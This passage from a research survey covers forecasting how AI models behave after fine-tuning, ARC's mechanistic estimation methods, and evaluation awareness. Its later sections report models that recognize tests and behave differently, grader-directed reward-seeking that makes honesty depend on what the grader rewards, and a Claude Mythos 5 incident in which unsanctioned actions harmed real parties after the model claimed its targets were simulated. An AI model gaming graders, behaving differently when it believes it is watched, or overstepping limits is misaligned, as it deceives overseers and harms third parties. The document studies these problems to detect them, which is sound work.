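After fine-tuning, it is easy to measure how often a model shows the trained behavior in the domain of the new data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that this rate linearly predicts the rate in other domains, much as accuracy on one distribution often predicts accuracy on another. For example, they trained five models on unsafe medical advice and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about home repairs. When they fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement).

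Knowing where the weights changed improves this forecast for unsafe advice. In the home-repair example, training only the first three layers gave a line with a slope of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37. The same difference appeared in all ten pairs of domains. For sycophancy, it mattered little which layers were trained.

### Requirements, timing and the base model

The methods differ in when they can be used and in what the forecaster has to know already.

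| Method | What it needs | Earliest use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | Base and fine-tuned weights, ordinary inputs | After training | Reveals a trigger only when someone uses it |
| Weight arithmetic | The same weights, examples of a trait and its opposite | During training | Misses traits that nobody named |
| Descriptions in words | Fine-tuned weights, thousands of labeled copies | After training | Fails on unfamiliar kinds of change |
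| Persona vectors | Training data, base model's activations, a named trait | Before training | Misses traits that nobody named |
| A model that reads the data | Training data, results of earlier training runs | Before training | Unclear value for open-ended behavior |

A forecast based on training data lets developers cancel a bad run before it starts, while one based on weight changes can be made even when the data are secret. A short trial run is a compromise between the two approaches. *TuneAhead* (2026) combines dataset statistics with signals from such a run to predict performance after fine-tuning, and it beat simpler predictors across more than 1,300 runs. The method may need new calibration runs for a substantially different base model.

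All of these methods have trouble with behavior that the base model already had. Subtracting the base weights removes whatever the base and fine-tuned models share, so a backdoor in the base model would not show up in the difference. Zhong and Raghunathan tried skipping the subtraction on five poisoned models. The method caught every trigger in two of them, but in another it flagged only 7% of prompts with the trigger, a lower rate than the 10% of ordinary inputs it flagged by mistake.

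Fine-tuning can also bring out features of a model that were present but seldom active. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), emergent misalignment uses internal directions that exist before fine-tuning. A measurement at the first training step predicted which test prompts would show the largest changes, with a correlation near 0.8. But the measurement for one dataset predicted the changes from another dataset almost as well, and even a harmless control dataset moved the model in the same direction on average. The measurement mostly identified prompts on which the model changes easily, and did little to distinguish a dangerous dataset from a safe one.

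How often a base model misbehaves is a poor guide to how fine-tuning will change its behavior. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the initial rate of misaligned answers had an AUC-ROC of only 0.410 as a predictor of which behaviors would increase. Forecasting the final rate therefore requires measuring the initial rate and predicting the change separately.

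## Computing expected behavior from the weights

Most of the weight-based forecasts so far depend on example inputs, past tests of similar models, or records of earlier training runs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to calculate a model's average behavior from its weights and a description of its inputs. The calculation should take less computation than running the model on enough random inputs to measure the average.

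The goal is to estimate the frequency defined at the start, the probability that a test C flags the model's output when inputs come from a distribution D. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes using a detector of catastrophic outputs as C. Developers would search for a distribution D on which the frequency is high, while training the model to lower it. They would have to re-estimate the frequency throughout training, and sampling is far too slow for that if catastrophes are rare. A clever model might also fool the detector, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

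### Three conditions with odds of one in a million

ARC illustrates the possible savings with a detector that flags an output only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling outputs until one is flagged would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew that the three conditions were independent could instead estimate the probability of each one separately, with about a million samples per condition, or 3 million in total. Both figures are for rough estimates, and greater precision would take more samples.

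The saving depends on the three conditions being independent, which the samples can't establish. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three hold. The true probability is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, but 3 million samples have a 99.7% chance of not including the trigger. Only an analysis of how the model computes its output could rule the trigger out.

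### The matching sampling principle

If someone runs a model on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the output's variance divided by N. ARC conjectures that a method based on the model's structure can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

Let M be an architecture and θ its weights. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times that of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

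1. G runs in time of order Time(M)/ε², which is what 1/ε² runs of the model would take.
2. The average squared error of G is no larger than that of sampling:
 E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

Here x is the random input to average over, and c is a second random input that determines which average to estimate. For example, c might be the opening of a prompt and x the rest. Without c, there would be only one average, and the explanation could simply contain it. But c can take far too many values for an explanation of limited length to list the average for each.

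"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC uses it for estimates that deduce a computation's average output from its structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a model with 20-bit inputs suggests that it almost always outputs 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. A sampling estimate of its average output would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the original estimate of 0 for the other million or so inputs. If the model always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until someone explains why it does, and ARC's conjecture implies that such an explanation exists.

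A mechanistic estimator can still run the model on some inputs, including randomly chosen ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, adds that these estimators usually rely on a series of unproved assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent, so their results are not proofs. The estimate for the three conditions is only partly mechanistic because it uses sampling for each condition.

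ARC believes the principle because a measurable pattern in a model's outputs should have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a rough analysis predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to state that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can run all 1,024 cases. With time for only 512, it would run those and assume 50% for the rest, which is slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates match sampling, but it expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

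ARC also tried to find a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough that its squared errors have a finite sum. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for mechanistic estimators by testing for that property. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) published a counterexample in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* on December 4. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, and they verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. It disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false.

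The property would have been an imperfect substitute anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their test inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often have it and are not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only weak evidence against the matching sampling principle, which does not require an advantage over sampling. But the principle is still partly informal, and it is hard to refute while one of its terms is undefined.

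### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main tool, cumulant propagation, sends a description of the whole input distribution through the network instead of sending individual inputs. The description consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of random quantities are their means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. In the formal definition, the average of a product equals a sum over every way of splitting its factors into groups:

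E[X] = κ(X)
E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)
E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z)

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply this to multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to every resulting number. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K:

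1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution. If the inputs are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix W, update the cumulants exactly. For the second order, κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) is the sum over all a and b of Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ κ(xₐ, xᵦ), where β stands for b. Higher orders use more copies of W.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the function by a series of polynomials suited to a bell curve, cut the series off, and compute the new cumulants from the old ones.
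4. Repeat for every layer, and return the means of the outputs.

A small network shows the effect of tracking more cumulants. Let the input x follow a standard normal distribution, and let the first layer compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The second layer adds them and applies ReLU again. The sum is |x|, which the second ReLU leaves unchanged, so the true mean output is about 0.798.

Each first-layer number has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If we track only these and treat the two numbers as independent, their sum has mean 0.798 and variance 0.682. Averaging ReLU over a bell curve with that mean and variance gives an estimate of 0.871. But the two numbers are never positive at the same time, so their covariance is −0.159. Including it reduces the variance of the sum to 0.363 and the estimate to 0.824. Some error remains because the sum is never negative, while a bell curve with the same mean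 and variance is below zero 9% of the time. Third- and higher-order cumulants describe that difference in shape.

In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons in a layer, so cutting off the series adds little error for these pairs. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues handle repeated neurons more precisely. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

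### Faster than sampling on wide random networks

Running an MLP of width n with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² operations, because each matrix has n² weights. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of order ε², so its total running time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic form of their algorithm matches this running time, and that a version which stores the cumulants more compactly takes time only of order n/ε². At large widths, the compact version is therefore faster than sampling by a factor of about n, ignoring constants.

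The speed comes from a tradeoff that favors wide networks, in which raising K by one multiplies the work by about n but also divides the squared error by about n. The guarantee for the faster version covers only fairly accurate estimates, with a squared error of at most order 1/n². The proof assumes a polynomial activation function, although the experiments used ReLU.

In those experiments, Wu and colleagues checked their estimates against averages from about 17 billion samples. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. In some four-layer cases, the algorithm reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often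 take longer than sampling on real hardware, because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimize them.

The method seems inherently less accurate on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers of width n, the squared error of the order-K method, divided by the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. If so, going from 4 to 32 layers at the same width would raise the limit on the third-order error by a factor of 8³, or 512. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required accuracy is very high.

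The larger restriction is that the weights must be random. ARC has found mechanistic estimates that compete with sampling for several other problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas. But none of those problems has learned parameters either, as Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. Training selects weights for their effect on the output, so particular high-order cumulants can become important, and an algorithm that keeps only low-order ones will miss them. ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which high-order cumulants to track, and to update that advice at every training step. It compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and the updating to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

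An experiment by Wu and colleagues gives some evidence of the difficulty. Because the estimates are smooth functions of the weights, the researchers could use them to train an eight-neuron-wide network to imitate a random one twice as wide. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the network stopped being random as it learned.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

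In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which invited others to improve on ARC's algorithms. Entrants' programs received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average activation of every neuron. Entrants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, scored the programs on the squared error of their last-layer estimates, with a discount of up to half for using less than the allowed computation.

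ARC's expectation was wrong for the first main phase, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organizers then switched to networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 closed on October 17, 2026. A final run on new networks was to determine the ranking, so a good public score did not guarantee a prize.

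jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's summary written with the help of a language model, describes the entries in more detail. Several strong ones ran each network on a fixed, evenly spread set of about 66,000 inputs and skipped neurons that almost never became active. One team also submitted an improved form of cumulant propagation. It had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method on the same networks, and 48% less than the fourth-order method at about 1/200 of the cost. Even so, its error was about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs.

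The same team got better results by combining the approaches. It computed a mechanistic estimate for the ninth layer, compared it with the sampled estimate for that layer, and used the difference to correct the sampled average at the last layer. The correction reduced the squared error by 17.6%. If the only goal is the most accurate forecast, a hybrid like this may be the best use of the weights for now. It would not help much with ARC's main concern, catastrophes too rare to appear in the samples.

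### Tiny trained networks

For trained networks, results fall far short of the ambition. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC judges an explanation of a model by how well it predicts the model's accuracy using a given amount of computation. If the model chooses among ten numbers, 10% is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis, and a good explanation should get much closer to the model's true accuracy. The largest model that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters, and ARC does not fully understand one with 432.

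Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used a stricter standard, mathematical proof, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. Running a model on every possible input proves its accuracy, but that proof is very long. A mechanistic understanding can shorten the proof by letting it cover many inputs at once. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, tested them on models from 151 random seeds, and found that a more faithful understanding of the model gave tighter bounds.

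The main obstacle was the part of the weights that looks like noise. A proof has to assume each unexplained error is as harmful as possible, and these worst cases add up from step to step. ARC's estimates can instead treat the errors as random and partly canceling. This makes the estimates more practical than proofs for large networks, but a model whose errors don't cancel could be far worse than estimated.

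### Estimating rare outputs

Calculating from the weights would help most with rare outputs, because plain sampling with N inputs gives almost no information about probabilities well below 1/N. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output of random MLPs exceeded a high threshold, using about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities near 2 in a million, about 100 times lower than 1/N, the relative error was under 30%. Their method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

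Results on trained language models are less favorable. Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a particular rare word fragment is a small transformer's top prediction for what comes next. Their importance sampling method searches for inputs that make the fragment likely, then corrects for the search by weighting each input, as in the reweighting of training data. Their main alternative works on internal activations. It runs the model on n ordinary inputs, splits each final activation into a part that favors the target fragment and a remainder, and recombines the parts in all n² ways, so a thousand inputs give a million artificial activations. Importance sampling performed better. It relies on running the model on actual inputs, but it isn't purely black-box because it uses the model's gradients to guide the search.

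*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) casts some doubt on that ranking. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers them, so it estimates their probability as zero. The main error measure in Wu and Hilton's 2024 paper is infinite for such estimates, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a forecaster would not have. The activation method avoids zeros, but it assumes that the two parts of each activation are independent, which is often false, so it tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

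Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also propose a method that approaches the rare output in stages. An event with probability 10⁻⁸, for instance, can be the last of eight stages that each have probability 1/10 given the one before. At every stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target and generates variations of them. With roughly symmetric penalties, it beat the strongest earlier method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that tendency.

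The extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues takes a different route and needs only the model's outputs. All of these methods get below the sampling limit by adding an assumption:

| Method | Tested on | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation | Random MLPs | Random weights and a known input distribution |
| Importance sampling | Transformers with up to four layers | The search finds the inputs that matter |
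| Recombined activations | The same | The two parts of an activation are independent |
| Approach in stages | The same | A fitted distribution resembles the real activations |
| Extrapolation from samples | Large language models | The trend in the largest risks continues, and the input distribution stays the same |

Of the methods in the table, extrapolation is currently the only practical one for a model already in use. It can miss a trigger unlike anything in the sample, because a trend in ordinary queries contains no information about that trigger. The activation methods share some of this weakness because they build on activations from ordinary inputs.

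### Obfuscated weights

Cryptography raises a general objection to predicting behavior from weights. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from the code than from running it. A neural network is a program, so there should be networks whose weights reveal nothing useful about rare behavior. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that analyzing the finished weights of such a network would be hopeless.

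This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a short explanation exist. Whoever scrambled the program could supply one by revealing the original. The explanation is hard to find from the scrambled program alone. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would obscure a network's workings this well, but ARC wants to train models against its estimates, and that would favor any weights whose estimates happen to be better than their actual behavior.

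In reply, ARC proposes recording structure as training adds it, before anything can hide it. A second version of the principle states that for every training procedure there is an explaining procedure that takes at most the same order of time, is given the same random choices, and builds up the explanation alongside the network. If explaining took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

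The reply means that forecasters would need access to the training run, so an outside evaluator who received only the finished weights could not use the method. No one yet knows how to record the structure, either. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example, and describes continued failure to find one as a potential "huge red flag."

### Learning the input distribution

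Even a perfect estimator needs a description of the inputs, and the weights don't show how often people will ask for homework help or relationship advice. ARC therefore accepts ordinary sampling for the inputs, though not for the model. It argues that training has optimized the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the world's data in that way.

*A Mike's-Eye View* suggests fitting a distribution to the available inputs and then calculating the model's average behavior over it. Suppose each input is a single number that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, and the model misbehaves whenever the number exceeds 3. If the true mean is 0, the model misbehaves on 0.135% of inputs. With 1,000 samples, estimating this rate by counting misbehaviors gives a typical error of 86% of the true value. Using the same samples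 to estimate the mean, and calculating the rate from that, reduces the typical error to about 10%. Counting would need nearly 70 times as many samples to be as accurate.

The gain comes from assuming the shape of the curve. If extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve allows, the calculated rate will be too low, and 1,000 samples may not reveal the problem. The fitted distribution also describes only the setting the samples came from. If the distribution shifts, the forecaster has to specify a new one, but recalculating is then easy. For example, if the mean rose to 1, the rate of misbehavior would rise to 2.3%. ARC has spent little time on this part of its program, and the distribution of real prompts has no simple formula like that of a bell curve.

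Christiano's estimate of a roughly 10% chance of success covers these missing parts. In *Returning to ARC*, he defines the goals as finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the methods to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about behavior that sampling cannot answer. If ARC is going to fail, he expects a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

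## Shifts between training and deployment that a model can recognize

Most of the shifts discussed so far come from changes in the world, such as a new X-ray machine or a different mix of users. Testing a model also changes its inputs, and a capable language model can often recognize the change. It may take an exam-style question as a sign of a test and a long, untidy conversation about a broken printer as a sign of real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone may be testing it, whether the model states this or the recognition appears only in its activations.

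The most important case for alignment is a policy (the rule by which a model chooses its outputs) that behaves well when it finds signs of training or testing but may not otherwise. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests models for deception, warns that a system that can both deceive and recognize when it is being evaluated could look harmless in evaluations and behave differently once deployed. Even accurate test results would then be a poor forecast of its behavior in deployment.

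### Goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, a model pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. In the standard example, published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and ran past the coin when they moved it. This is underspecification, because "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level.

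Training data that separate the two goals can prevent this. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that had to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first the agent just moved up and left. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. The policy's estimated complexity rose in steps as its regret, the reward it was missing, fell.

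A developer who suspects goal misgeneralization can move the coin and watch how the policy behaves. This may not work on a policy that depends on signs of testing, because a level with a moved coin may contain such signs. The developer would have to build a test without them, or find evidence of that dependence inside the model.

### What the guarantees from data still cover

Suppose a model treats a share t of test inputs and a share q of deployment inputs as tests. It misbehaves at rate m₁ on inputs it treats as tests and at rate m₀ on all others. The overall rates are

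in tests: t·m₁ + (1 − t)·m₀,
in deployment: q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀,

so the deployment rate is higher than the test rate by (t − q)(m₀ − m₁).

For example, the model might recognize every test, mistake 5% of deployment inputs for tests, and misbehave only on 1% of the inputs it takes for real. The tests would then show no misbehavior, while the deployment rate would be 0.95%. More tests of the same kind would not help. Each of the data-based methods runs into this problem in a different way:

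| Method | What goes wrong | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between distributions | The distance is near its maximum | The bound, which is too high to be useful |
| Reweighting | Tests don't cover inputs without signs of testing | The forecast for deployment inputs that look like tests |
| Invariance | Signs of testing are present in every environment | Any variables it returns are causes, under the usual assumptions |
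| Confidence | The model may misbehave with high confidence | Nothing specific to this shift |
| Agreement between models | Models with similar training may respond to the same signs | A scattered plot is still a warning |
| Extrapolation from samples | Deployment queries come from a different distribution | The forecast for more queries like the tests |

Reweighting can again use either the whole input or a short summary of it, such as topic and length. Weights based on the whole input miss most deployment inputs, because the tests could never include them, and the average weight in the example would be 0.05 when it should be 1. If the weights use only topic and length, they could look fine even though the rate of misbehavior for a given topic and length changes in deployment.

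One guarantee holds without any assumption about why the model misbehaves. Let T be the distribution of test inputs. For any model and any kind of misbehavior, the rates in tests and in deployment differ by at most

max over A of |Q(A) − T(A)|,

where A is any set of inputs. This follows because a set of inputs on which a model misbehaves is one possible choice of A. The maximum is also the advantage of the best possible test detector, meaning the share of tests it flags minus the share of deployment inputs it flags by mistake. If no detector could tell the tests from deployment, the model couldn't either, and a test would measure its deployment behavior even if it suspected that every input was a test. The sampling limit on rare behaviors would still apply.

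### Tests built from production traffic

OpenAI has worked on evaluations based on real production traffic since December 2025. Williams and colleagues simulate deployment by regenerating replies in old ChatGPT conversations, and they also checked whether these simulations look like tests. They used GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy classified each conversation as an evaluation or not. One monitor checked for reasoning in which the model recognized an alignment test, and another checked for metagaming, which is reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the scenario.

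| Source of the inputs | Judged to be an evaluation | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

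The detector mostly relied on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures roughly show how far the tests are from deployment. Even for OpenAI-Proof QA, the detector's advantage was 0.9889 − 0.0538, or about 0.935 out of a possible 1. On an equal mixture of those questions and real traffic, it would be right almost 97% of the time. If the density ratios were all between 1/10 and 10, it could be right at most 91% of the time, so reweighting these questions to match deployment would not work.

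For simulated deployment, the detector's advantage was about 0.003 in absolute value. Suppose a model recognized tests exactly as well as this detector, and misbehaved on 1% of the inputs it took for real and none of those it took for tests. Its rate of misbehavior would be about 0.946% in deployment, 0.949% in the simulation, and 0.011% on the question-and-answer test.

This is encouraging, but a detector's advantage only sets a lower limit on the distance. The detector had to separate evaluations in general from real traffic, so one trained specifically on simulated deployment might do better. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations from its own deployment. In an actual forecast, an older model has written the earlier replies, and a new model might detect that they differ from its own.

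The realistic inputs also seem to make forecasts more accurate. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use production prompts that had previously provoked misbehavior. They used each method to predict whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with a new model. For changes of at least 1.5-fold, simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the existing tests in 7.

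For agents that work with tools, the test must also imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a language model invent the tools' replies. GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real session out of pairs with the same beginning. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. When the simulating model was given the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still find differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

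The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar approach when testing whether models would sabotage safety research. Its test environment simulates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. AISI ran it with task descriptions from its own staff's real use of a coding agent, which helps separate clues in the task from clues elsewhere in the setup. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) reports that none of the models tested could reliably tell the resulting sessions from real deployment data.

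People without access to private logs can use public conversations to forecast a model's behavior. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more.

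If a policy misbehaves only when signs of real use are unusually strong, its failures could still be too rare to appear in a realistic simulation. Williams and colleagues add that if a new model has abilities or tools its predecessor lacked, old conversations may not lead to the situations in which it would misbehave.

OpenAI now combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits in which investigators search for misbehavior (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). For agents that work on long tasks, OpenAI also turned failures from real use into tests, and found that better performance on these tests led to safer behavior in production. This suggests that tests based on real incidents measure something relevant to deployment, though each one starts from a failure that somebody has already noticed.

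### How often recent models suspect a test

Tests are becoming easier for models to recognize, or at least models more often mention that they might be being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

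*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem.

In the notation above, 96% is a rough value for t, the share of test inputs that the model treats as tests. It is rough because a suspicion isn't a firm belief, and it applies only to that one test. To predict the model's behavior in deployment, we would also need q, the share of real inputs that raise the same suspicion, and the difference between m₀ and m₁, which measures how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior.

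### Whether recognizing a test changes behavior

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. The direction of the effect is less predictable than suggested by the usual worry that models behave better when they recognize a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to respond safely. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable production situations.

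Hsu and Arnesen link this to what the model thinks a test is for. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective for the test. In an experiment, telling the agent it was under evaluation did not significantly change its performance, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its performance a lot, in opposite directions. For example, a model that suspects a test measures persistence might ignore a warning it would otherwise obey.

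A single share t is therefore too coarse, because the rate of misbehavior depends on which test the model thinks it is taking. For the same reason, a high rate of evaluation awareness doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it thought it was being tested, and bad results in an obvious test don't prove that it would misbehave in deployment.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In an AISI evaluation in the summer of 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network and had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

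*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so a sincere mistake about the setting can't explain those attacks. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies. It recommends treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

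Newer models behaved better in this kind of test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Either better training or greater awareness of being evaluated would produce the improvement, but the two lead to different forecasts because better training should lower m₀, while greater awareness would only raise t.

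### Reward-seeking

A model's behavior can depend on signs that it is being tested even if the model has no long-term plan to deceive. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that a grader scores highly, may teach the model to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A reward-seeker and a model with the intended goals behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

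Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about the grader and measure whether its behavior follows. They do this by fine-tuning it on invented articles and textbook passages that treat a fact as true. One belief alone would be ambiguous. If a model learns that graders like a certain style of code and begins to write in that style, it may have concluded that users like it too, or the documents may simply have reminded it of the style. The method therefore has three steps:

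1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature f and another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
3. Subtract the second copy's rate of f from the first copy's. The result is the grader gap.

If the first copy shows the feature in 80% of its outputs and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the developer, and near zero for a model that followed neither the grader nor the developer, or that responded only to mentions of the feature.

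They applied this to several stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. With neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. All the gaps should have grown if the cause were that later versions absorb documents better in general, which they may well do.

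The result extends to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The early version behaved much the same whichever behavior it believed the grader rewarded, while the late version's honesty depended strongly on that belief. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it correctly guessed what was being tested, so passing would be weak evidence of how honest it is when there is no grader.

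Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models with known tendencies. Two were open-weight models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in their grading. For one, based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less for the other, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to exploit flaws less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please the user, the grader or the developer, and on short programming tasks the measure correctly identified the authority each time.

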